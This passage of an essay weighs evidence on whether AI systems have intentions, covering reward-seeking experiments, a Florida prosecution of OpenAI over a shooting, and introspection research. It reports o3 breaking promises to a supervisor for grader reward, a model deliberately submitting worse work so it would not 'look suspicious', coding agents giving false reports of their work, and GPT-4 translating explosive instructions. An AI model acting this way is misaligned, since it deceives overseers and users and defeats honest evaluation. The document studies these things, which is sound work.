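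Ward and colleagues also tried some informal demonstrations with GPT-4, now an old model. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead.

Another demonstration went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In either case, the researchers changed more than whether the user already knew how to make C-4, which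 was the only fact they meant to change.

A thermostat also passes the behavioural test. It stops heating if sunshine warms the room, so it "intends" the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it fits better the more a system behaves like a rational agent. The test is therefore better at identifying *what* an agent intends than at showing that something is an agent. Evidence of flexible planning and stable beliefs is more useful for showing that.

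Researchers could run the test on the sales agent by telling it that the customer's screen has a fault and will show "twelve months" whatever it types. They would also need to give it a small penalty for each false statement. Otherwise lying and honesty would both score 10, and the agent might keep lying because it had no reason to stop. If the agent then switched to the truth, it had probably been lying in order to make the customer believe the false statement.

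It would be easier to compare customers who are still deciding with customers who have already bought the cover, since lying to the second group earns nothing. KnownLieBench made a similar comparison by questioning models with and without a business reason to lie. The lies seem to depend on the incentive. But adding an incentive also changes the wording of the instructions, which caused trouble in the C-4 case.

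### Keeping a goal when things go wrong

Gervais and Nay's coding experiment is closer to Bratman's idea of intention. They randomised the order and severity of the failures the agent met while building its web server. The agent never swapped its goal for an easier one, and it almost never just repeated a failed command. When it gave up, it explained what had stopped it. It finished more often when all four kinds of failure occurred together than when the failures were mild, apparently because small fixes were hopeless and it had to start again with a different design. Sometimes it switched to another programming language. In some of the trials that Gervais and Nay counted as giving up, it had written a complete program that the sabotaged computer couldn't run.

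This is what we would expect from an agent that had settled on a goal and was choosing means to reach it. But although Gervais and Nay measured how many strategies the agent tried, how often it recovered and how long it persisted, the only figure they report is that it changed its goal in none of fifty trials. Even if the trials were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 6 per cent. They also don't name the model or give completion rates, so we can't tell how much better the agent did under the worst conditions, or whether the difference was due to chance.

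The negotiation experiment is closer to the sales agent's lie, but the evidence from it is weaker. All hundred negotiations ended in agreement, and Gervais and Nay describe the agents' misrepresentations as "consistent" without counting them. They also didn't test whether the buyer would still invent a budget ceiling after the seller had offered its lowest price, when the lie would be useless. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the buyer invented the ceiling to get a lower price or just because negotiators tend to say such things.

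### Changing what a model believes

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, made a comparison of this kind using models trained by reinforcement learning. During this training, an automated grader scores a model's output, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two are impossible to tell apart while the grader rewards what the developers want.

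To separate them, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained them on invented documents, such as company memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers didn't put these claims in the instructions because a capable model might recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

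The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training. Both versions had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, and keeping the promise meant failing a coding task. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
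| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

By Ward and colleagues' definition, the late version broke the promise mostly as a means to the grader's approval, since it rarely did so when honesty would also earn approval. The early version's behavior depended much less on what it believed about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The study is some of the best evidence yet that a model can do harmful things in pursuit of a goal, and that training can strengthen this tendency.

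The researchers also checked the method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then measured whose preferences each copy followed in harmless matters of coding style. The method mostly identified whom each copy had been trained to please, though on three of four sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tested a copy that Redwood Research had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, it shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

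The main result warrants caution because it comes from a single training run of a model that several newer ones have surpassed, and the researchers tested versions without safety training. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers looked for other explanations of the growing gap, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted for it.

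The experiment also leaves open whether the model intended to deceive the supervisor, because it varied what the model believed about the grader, not whether the supervisor believed the promise. The supervisor's false belief might have been part of the plan or a by-product of finishing the task. In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was striking, the model planned to make the promise and break it, and called this "explicit deception".

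Højmark and colleagues describe a more telling incident, taken from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It would have had no reason to make its work worse if nobody was going to be suspicious, so it seems to have intended to create a false impression. This is only one incident, though, and the interpretation relies on the model's own account of its reasons.

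### Playing a part

A sceptic can accept these results and still deny that the model intends anything. On one view, a language model is playing a character. Its training text includes thousands of stories about crooked salesmen, and it takes on that role when told to raise revenue. Developers do train models to play characters. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes work on an "ideal persona" for its assistant, Claude.

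To test this explanation, researchers could vary the character and the incentive separately. They might introduce the sales agent as a scrupulous adviser in some chats and a pushy salesman in others, and make lying profitable in only half of the chats with each character. If the agent lied whenever it was the pushy salesman, even when lying earned nothing, role-play would explain the lies better than a goal would. If it lied as either character, but only when lying was profitable, role-play would explain very little.

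The o3 result is hard to attribute to a role suggested by the instructions, because both copies had the same task. A sceptic could reply that the model was playing an AI system that wants a high score, but a character that has a goal, and chooses different means when its beliefs change, already does much of what an intentional agent does. Even if the sales agent is only playing a con man, the customer loses $180, whereas an actor in that role would return the wallet when the scene ends.

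Role-play may therefore affect *who* has the intention more than whether there is one. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask the same question about belief, which could belong to the underlying model, to one running copy or to the model in a particular persona. They let models reason, then split the conversation into branches and compared the beliefs in each. The models' beliefs changed meaningfully as they reasoned, so it will sometimes be useful to attribute a belief to a running copy rather than to the underlying model.

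### Continuing a pattern

Another sceptical explanation is that a model only continues patterns in the text it learned from. Sales chats and negotiations often contain exaggeration, so a model that produces likely text will exaggerate too, whether or not this achieves anything. Gervais and Nay's negotiations can't rule this out, because inventing a budget ceiling is a common opening tactic.

A better test would use a case where understating the guarantee loses the sale. Suppose researchers told the sales agent that this customer always buys extra cover from shops that describe the guarantee accurately, and never from shops that don't. A model only continuing a pattern would tend to keep understating the guarantee, while one pursuing revenue would describe it accurately.

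The coding agent dropped methods that didn't work, which is some evidence against simple pattern completion, though it could have been imitating the many programmers who describe doing the same in online discussions. The comparison between the two versions of o3 is stronger evidence. Both learned from the same invented documents and faced the same task, yet changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the early version's behavior by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. Something other than the documents must explain the difference, and reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate because it rewards results.

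Pattern completion and intention may also be compatible. Saying that a model predicts the next word describes how it produces its output, much as saying that neurons fire describes how a brain produces speech. We can't tell from either description whether the whole process keeps track of a goal and selects means to reach it.

### Changing the wording

The most practical objection is that small changes in wording can change what a model does. If the sales agent lies when told to "raise revenue" but not when told to "increase sales", it would be odd to attribute a firm intention to it.

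Smolin and Wilder tested whether models' beliefs remain stable under such changes. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden killer in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and others offered a bet. They then tried to explain all the answers about a case with a single number representing how strongly the model believed something, such as that the patient had the disease.

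Smolin and Wilder could predict the decisions of the most capable models well, using the number that best fitted each model's probability estimates. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where guessing would score roughly 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. Weaker models were much less predictable and more likely to give inconsistent answers, such as saying that an event had a 60 per cent chance of happening and then turning down a bet on it at two to one.

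These results make it harder to dismiss capable models' apparent beliefs as mere sensitivity to wording, but they don't establish that the models have goals. A weather forecaster can have firm, consistent beliefs about tomorrow's rain without wanting it to rain.

Researchers could test the sales agent by rewording its instructions in twenty ways that keep the incentive the same, then making one change that removes it. Suppose the agent lied in 45 to 55 per cent of chats under every rewording, but in only 5 per cent once it could no longer sell extra cover. That would be good evidence that the incentive affected how often it lied and that the wording had little effect. If the rate instead varied from 5 to 90 per cent across the rewordings, there would be little reason to say the agent had a stable intention.

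The experiments support the view that some current AI systems have intentions in List's undemanding sense, at least during a task. Some models keep track of facts consistently, and some systems work around obstacles to a goal and change what they do when they come to believe that something else will achieve the goal. The evidence is weaker for the specific intention that fraud requires, because few experiments check whether a model would still have lied if the victim's false belief had been useless to it. The wide differences in lying on KnownLieBench also suggest that results for one model don't hold for others.

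### Scoring how intentional a system is

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a general score for AI systems. An evaluator rates a system from 0 to 4 on five features:

- **Purpose:** it works towards a stable objective.
- **Foresight:** it anticipates the consequences of what it does.
- **Volition:** it starts things without being told to.
- **Temporal commitment:** it sticks to a plan over time and through interruptions.
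- **Coherence:** its steps fit its goals and its explanations.

The average of the five ratings puts the system in one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer human supervision. Suppose the sales agent gets 4 for purpose, 3 each for foresight, volition and coherence, and 1 for temporal commitment, because it forgets everything when a chat ends. Its average is 2.8, which puts it at level 2. If the retailer lets it remember customers and follow up with them, its rating for temporal commitment might rise to 3. The average would then be 3.2, which is level 3.

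The example supports Chiappetta and Mahari's main point, that companies partly choose how intentional their systems are when they decide how much memory, planning and freedom to give them. But the score measures a capacity and doesn't show what a system intended on a particular occasion. An honest agent that helps customers over several weeks could score higher than one that tells a single opportunistic lie. Chiappetta and Mahari call the score a proposal and haven't yet tested whether different evaluators would agree on the ratings. They also warn that a system might behave differently during an evaluation.

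### Looking inside the model

The score and all the experiments so far rely on behaviour. Interpretability researchers instead study the numbers a model computes internally. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that investigations at Anthropic into model misconduct often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The cases include attacks on real people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

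Investigators can still read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Internal evidence has revealed things that written reasoning didn't. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of the training episodes sampled, even though neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned. This is stronger evidence than finding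 the representation alone, because a model can represent something without acting on it. For example, an honest sales agent might represent the possibility of deceiving a customer in order to avoid doing so.

To get similar evidence about the sales agent, researchers would have to show three things. The first is that the agent represented the true five-year guarantee while it wrote "twelve months", which would rule out an honest mistake. The second is that it represented the customer's false belief as leading to a sale. The third is that it stops lying when they suppress that link. This would come close to testing Ward and colleagues' definition directly, because the definition depends on how the agent represents the situation.

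Nobody can yet do this reliably enough to settle a disputed case. Anthropic's interpretability team no longer mainly aims to explain fully how models work, and concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025. The tools are improving, though. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved technique for reading the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Anthropic's researchers ask readers to treat such updates like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

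Even perfect tools wouldn't settle the question for everyone. Someone who accepts functionalism, as List does, could treat the three findings about the sales agent as nearly decisive, because they would show that its internal states function as beliefs and goals. Someone who takes Dennett's view may be satisfied with the agent's behaviour alone. But a lawyer who takes the *Model Penal Code*'s phrase "conscious object" literally could accept all three findings and still deny that the agent had any purpose.

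## Can intent be proved against the company behind a chatbot?

Prosecutors in Florida face many of these questions as they investigate OpenAI over what its chatbot, ChatGPT, told Phoenix Ikner. Ikner faces murder charges over a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 that killed two people and wounded six.

### From investigation to injunction request

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, announced the criminal investigation on 21 April 2026, after prosecutors' initial review of Ikner's chat logs. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), he said that Ikner had asked what gun and ammunition to use and when he would find the most people on campus. He added in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would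 be facing charges for murder".

OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers using information widely available online, and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful, as Schneider (2026) reports in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*.

On 1 June Florida also brought a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that, minutes before the shooting, ChatGPT explained how Ikner's handgun worked, and that it had earlier discussed what makes a school shooting national news. Several of these exchanges are taken from a lawsuit by a victim's widow, and they remain allegations. According to WIXY, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is "a general-purpose tool" that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes. After time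 in federal court, the suit returned to state court in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for AI companies on 8 September. On 28 September he asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it added more safety measures, as Kveglis (2026) reports in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. The judge could grant that request without finding that anyone at OpenAI intended a crime, because an injunction is meant to prevent harm.

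The criminal investigation was still open in September. FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reports that investigators were looking at what executives knew about the chatbot's behaviour and what they intended with certain designs. No charges against OpenAI appear to have followed.

### If ChatGPT were a person

Uthmeier reasons that Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, meaning the helper is as guilty as the person who commits it. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* quotes him as saying that if the bot were a person, prosecutors would charge it as a principal in first-degree murder.

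This leaves out the helper's intent. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that aiding and abetting typically requires the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, and that knowing about it is not enough. Florida's standard jury instruction similarly requires that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen.

Suppose a gun-shop clerk explains to a customer how a pistol works, and the customer's friend later repeats the explanation to him word for word. The customer then shoots his business partner. If the friend wanted the partner dead and the clerk thought he was helping a nervous beginner, only the friend is an accomplice.

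A person who had answered all of Ikner's questions would be in a worse position than the clerk. Florida alleges that the conversations also covered Hitler, the Oklahoma City bombing and the use of violence for political change. A jury could infer that this person knew what was coming and perhaps, if he kept volunteering help, that he wanted it. Some judges might require only knowledge. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeal court cleared a man whose telephone answering service had prostitutes among its customers, but suggested that for a very serious crime, a supplier's knowledge might be enough to show intent. So Uthmeier may well be right that prosecutors would charge a human in ChatGPT's place, but they would still have to persuade a jury about that person's state of mind.

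It is much harder to believe that ChatGPT wanted the shooting to succeed. By Ward and colleagues' definition, ChatGPT intended the deaths only if they were part of its reason for answering as it did. It would presumably tell any student when the student union is busy, and explain to any new pistol owner how the gun works. If so, the deaths played no part in its reasons. The washing-machine agent is different, because its lie earned nothing unless the customer believed it.

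Investigators could check this by giving the same model Ikner's questions without the signs of violence. If its answers barely changed, that would suggest it had missed or ignored the danger, not that it had wanted anyone to die.

### Whose purpose would make OpenAI guilty?

Prosecutors can't charge ChatGPT, so they would have to attribute a purpose to OpenAI. Under *respondeat superior*, they would need an employee who wanted to help with the killings and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. Florida's complaint describes executives who cared more about growth than safety, which falls far short of wanting the killings. Diamantis's idea of treating an algorithm like an employee wouldn't help much either, because the court would then need to find that ChatGPT had the purpose.

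The records that prosecutors have demanded better fit a case that doesn't depend on intent. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, prosecutors subpoenaed two years of OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organisational charts and staff lists for three dates, including the day of the shooting. These records could show who was supposed to deal with threats and what rules they followed, but are unlikely to show that anyone wanted a threat carried out.

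Pooling what everyone at the company knew would help prosecutors somewhat. Perhaps a safety researcher at OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes answers people who are planning violence, while the company's servers held Ikner's messages. A court willing to combine the two might find that OpenAI had all the information it needed to see the danger. But it's a strain to say that a company knows what one of its hundreds of millions of users is planning because his messages are on its servers. Prosecutors would do better to show that OpenAI's software had flagged the conversation or could easily have done so, though that still wouldn't establish a purpose.

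Systems intentionality gives prosecutors more evidence to use. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking because long conversations bring in subscriptions and training data. Its complaint cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". In her own suit, quoted by News From The States, the widow similarly calls the replies to Ikner "the foreseeable result" of a system designed to keep users engaged rather than refuse.

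If the evidence supports this, a court using Bant's model could find that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to keep answering people like Ikner, but could not easily find that it intended anyone to die. OpenAI would have earned just as much if Ikner had used ChatGPT and hurt nobody, so the deaths were neither its goal nor a means to it. The owner of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* was in much the same position.

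The Australian college dropped its safeguards when enrolments were falling. If an internal memo recorded that OpenAI had similarly weakened a filter for violent requests because the filter was driving customers away, prosecutors would have strong evidence of recklessness, meaning that the company had consciously disregarded a risk. But recklessness wouldn't make OpenAI an accomplice to murder.

### Companies that knew about a danger

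Prosecutors might therefore consider manslaughter. In Florida this includes causing a death by culpable negligence, roughly reckless disregard for human life. Prosecutors would also have to show that OpenAI caused deaths that another person chose to bring about, which is difficult in itself. Earlier attempts to convict manufacturers this way are not encouraging.

In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. The prosecution argued that Ford's executives knew about the flaw and the risk, and disregarded both to save money. Just Security takes the acquittal as a sign of how hard such cases are to prove. But a change in Indiana law meant that the prosecution had to concentrate on Ford's failure to warn owners or repair their cars in the 41 days before the crash, so a juror could have thought the design reckless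 and still voted to acquit.

Uber never faced a jury over the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom its self-driving test car killed in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Just Security concludes that it is difficult to hold the makers of autonomous technology criminally liable unless the harm was clearly foreseeable or they disregarded a known risk. The case is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true. Federal investigators later found that Uber's software made no provision for pedestrians who cross a road away from a crossing, which is a common danger. Prosecutors may have been influenced as much by having a driver to charge as by the difficulty of holding Uber liable.

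Just Security contrasts these cases with *People v. Knoller*, in which Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their building. The dogs had threatened or attacked people and other animals, or got out of control, about thirty times before, and people had repeatedly told Knoller to muzzle and train them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court later held that a murder conviction required her to have known that she was endangering someone's life, but did not require her to have known that death was highly probable.

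Knoller was an individual, so the court didn't have to decide whose awareness counted. But the case suggests looking for specific warnings at OpenAI that came before the shooting. Florida's complaint lists many deaths and attacks linked to ChatGPT, but most of them happened or became public after April 2025. The clearest exception is the vehicle explosion outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas in January 2025, which a man had used ChatGPT to help plan, but that is one incident, compared with thirty in Knoller's case. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office also accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. Those warnings could matter more if prosecutors can produce them.

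The same list would be stronger evidence in a prosecution over later killings. Uthmeier's office is also investigating ChatGPT's part in the deaths of two University of South Florida students in 2026. By then, OpenAI could hardly say it had never heard of people using ChatGPT to plan violence.

### Companies that helped criminals

Prosecutors have sometimes proved purpose against the people behind an online service. In 2018 the US Department of Justice seized Backpage, which it called the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads, and charged seven people involved in running it. According to Just Security, staff removed explicit offers of sex from ads before publishing them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. They also capped the number of reports they sent to a centre for missing and exploited children. Two officers of the company pleaded guilty and testified.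 A jury later convicted three more people, one of them only of money laundering.

In 2014, prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that it continued after repeated warnings from federal agencies and Congress. Its competitor UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. FedEx went to trial before a judge without a jury, and prosecutors dropped the charges four days in without explaining why. The judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly and never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. He had reportedly also doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx intended anyone to distribute drugs illegally.

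Just Security picks out three differences between Backpage and FedEx, which the table applies to OpenAI as well.

| | Backpage | FedEx | OpenAI, on Florida's account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How specific was the help? | Staff edited individual ads | Ordinary deliveries | ChatGPT wrote replies to one man's questions |
| Did law-abiding customers get the same help? | No, advice on disguising ads was useful only to people selling sex illegally | Yes | Yes, for the most part |
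| Did the company shape its business around the crime? | Yes, it pursued the market after a competitor left it | No | No, it wanted to keep all users talking |

OpenAI resembles FedEx in who received its help and how it ran its business. It looks more like Backpage in how specific the help was, but at Backpage people edited the ads and knew why. Prosecutors could show jurors the edits and the instructions behind them. If ChatGPT tailored its answers to a killer, OpenAI may have no employee who did anything similar.

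The FedEx case is a shaky precedent because no judge ruled on whether the evidence was good enough. The US Supreme Court gave firmer guidance in a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued several social media companies under an anti-terrorism statute. They argued the companies had aided the attack by letting the group use their services and by recommending its posts and videos to users. The Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and held that knowing about the group and failing to remove it wasn't enough.

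That decision gives OpenAI a good deal of support, but the cases differ. The recommendation software didn't create the group's videos and treated them like any others, whereas ChatGPT composed its answers for Ikner during a conversation. The Court also said that more help can make up for less knowledge, and vice versa. The widow could argue that tailored answers are a much larger contribution than a hosted video. That argument would help her more than it would help prosecutors, who would still need to show that somebody wanted the crime to succeed.

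### Judging the design instead

A civil court can examine a chatbot's design without asking what anyone intended. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become absorbed in conversations with one of its characters, took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

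Both issues have come up again over the Florida State shooting. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product at all, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The widow has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her claims, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the court follows *Garcia*, much will depend on how she frames her case. Arguing that ChatGPT should never tell people when a student union is busy would be risky, because that is a complaint about information. A safer argument would be that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to detect where a conversation was heading and stop, or alert someone.

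Several of Florida's own claims work similarly. PPC Land (2026) lists deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Although the state alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" killers, it could win on negligence or strict liability without proving that anyone at OpenAI wanted a killing.

Fraudulent misrepresentation depends on a state of mind, but the relevant statements are OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT's safety and reliability, which people wrote and approved. If an employee knew that one of those claims was false and published it to win customers, a court could attribute that knowledge and intent to OpenAI under the ordinary rules. *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Waagmeester, 2026) describes the state's case as a claim that OpenAI should have known about the danger.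 Proving that would be enough for negligence but not for fraud. So the intent Florida has the best chance of proving is an intent to mislead customers about the chatbot, which doesn't depend on what the chatbot was trying to do.

### What the proposed law would change

Uthmeier's proposal would let prosecutors charge a company whose AI system participates in a crime. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, it would apply to any company that owns, controls or distributes the system, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. A convicted company could have to pay fines, compensate victims, accept a court-appointed monitor or suspend its business in Florida. Lawmakers won't consider the proposal before March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session.

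When Uthmeier announced the proposed law, his office didn't release the full text or specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). In State AG Report's summary, which doesn't mention the company's state of mind, a business is liable if its AI system "is involved in a crime". On that description, a company could be held liable without proof of its intent.

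Much depends on what counts as participating in a crime. If a chatbot must meet the usual test for an accomplice, prosecutors would have to prove that it wanted the crime to succeed, which may be harder than proving this of a person. If giving a criminal useful answers is enough, a company could be guilty because its chatbot told a burglar when a museum closes. Uthmeier seems to favor something closer to the second standard. He said that an AI system that chooses the time and place is "not a silent tool", and that the company that built it is therefore not a bystander.

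American courts have accepted crimes with no mental element mainly for regulatory offences with light penalties, and losing the right to do business in Florida is a heavy one. A legislature could meet this objection by requiring proof that the company knew its system was giving criminals this kind of help, or recklessly disregarded the risk. Prosecutors would then have to show that the company had received warnings like those in *Knoller*, and the company could point to its safeguards in its defence. Such a law would be close to Abbott and Sarch's proposal to punish companies for failing to supervise their systems.

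The proposal might not cover the washing-machine retailer. In the Florida State case, a human is accused of the crime in which ChatGPT allegedly took part. But when the retailer's sales agent lies about the guarantee, it isn't helping a human criminal, so there may be no crime for it to take part in unless a court is willing to find that the agent itself intended to deceive.

The new offence also could not be applied to the Florida State shooting, because the US Constitution forbids states to punish people or companies under criminal laws passed after the event. Prosecutors in that case can use only the existing law on accomplices and manslaughter.

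## Can a model report accurately why it acted?

Suppose the washing-machine customer learns that the guarantee lasts five years and asks the sales agent why it lied. It replies, "I understated the guarantee because I wanted you to buy the cover. I'm sorry." The same reply from a human salesman would be strong evidence of fraud. How much it proves about the agent depends on what information the agent can access about its earlier answer, and on what else might have produced the apology.

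### What the agent has access to

The agent might report what it did, what its instructions were, what reasoning it wrote down, or what actually led it to lie. A model works from its context, which is the text the system gives it at each step. Unless the deployer adds memory, this text is the model's only record of a conversation.

| What it might report | If the customer continues the old chat | If she opens a new chat |
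| --- | --- | --- |
| What it did | Its messages are in the context, and usually its searches of the product record too | No access, unless the retailer supplies the log |
| Its instructions | In the context | In the context, but the retailer may have changed them since |
| The reasoning it wrote down | Sometimes in the context, though some systems drop it after each answer | No access, unless the retailer supplies the log |
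| What led it to lie | Possibly some traces of its earlier internal activity | No trace of that occasion, only the tendencies that training left in the weights |

The last row is the one that matters for intent. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when someone asks a model to explain an answer, the explanation comes from a separate computation that takes the answer as part of its input. Nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever produced the answer. It could produce a plausible reason from the text alone, as the customer could.

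In a new chat, the agent has the same tendencies but can't remember this customer. It may know something about those tendencies, since researchers have found that models trained to make risky choices can describe themselves as risk-seeking.

### Reports of what the agent did

Coding agents sometimes misreport their own actions, even though these should be the easiest thing for them to report, because the record is usually in their context. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the logs of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of the reports. In one session, an agent said it had fixed a database, but its code was discarding every command it should have run.

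Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files. In 68 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent read no part of at least one file. In 80 per cent of those runs, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Nobody had told the agents to hide anything. Smyth and colleagues deliberately draw no conclusion about intent, since a false claim might be a lie or just a careless summary.

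An agent's report is even weaker evidence of what the agent didn't do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that across 5,115 sessions, agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of these omissions are unavoidable when a typical session has 59 actions, but they mean an agent may have done something it doesn't mention.

Investigators can check these claims against the logs, but they can't check a claim about a motive that way, so it matters a good deal whether a model can detect its own motives.

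### Tests of introspection

Introspection, in this research, means reporting on an internal state without inferring it from one's own earlier words. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models by planting a known state and asking about it. For example, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It never reported an injection when there was none.

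Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the customer's question. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, forced it to respond with an unrelated word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the sentence, the model was more likely to accept the word as intentional, and it made up a reason for saying it. Adding the pattern after the forced word didn't have this effect.

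This is good evidence that a model's claim about what it meant can depend on its earlier internal state as well as the transcript. It is also a reason for caution, because the model hadn't chosen the word and gave a false reason for it.

Later experiments have made the first result look less impressive. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues disturbed a model's processing of one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The model, OLMo 3 32B, was right 89.6 per cent of the time, against 11.1 per cent for guessing. When they introduced the disturbance at a later stage of processing, it was right only 37.7 per cent of the time. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could often find the disturbed sentence, and did better than chance even when the network's weights were random. A model might therefore pass this test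 by detecting an obvious trace of the disturbance, without any general ability to inspect itself.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives more reason to doubt what a model says about its motives. The researchers injected a "pain" state that changed how a model behaved. They could still detect the state where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, models reported the state no more often than in comparison trials, except in one case where they reported it 2.2 percentage points more often. So a state can influence what a model does, and still be present when someone asks about it, without appearing in the answer.

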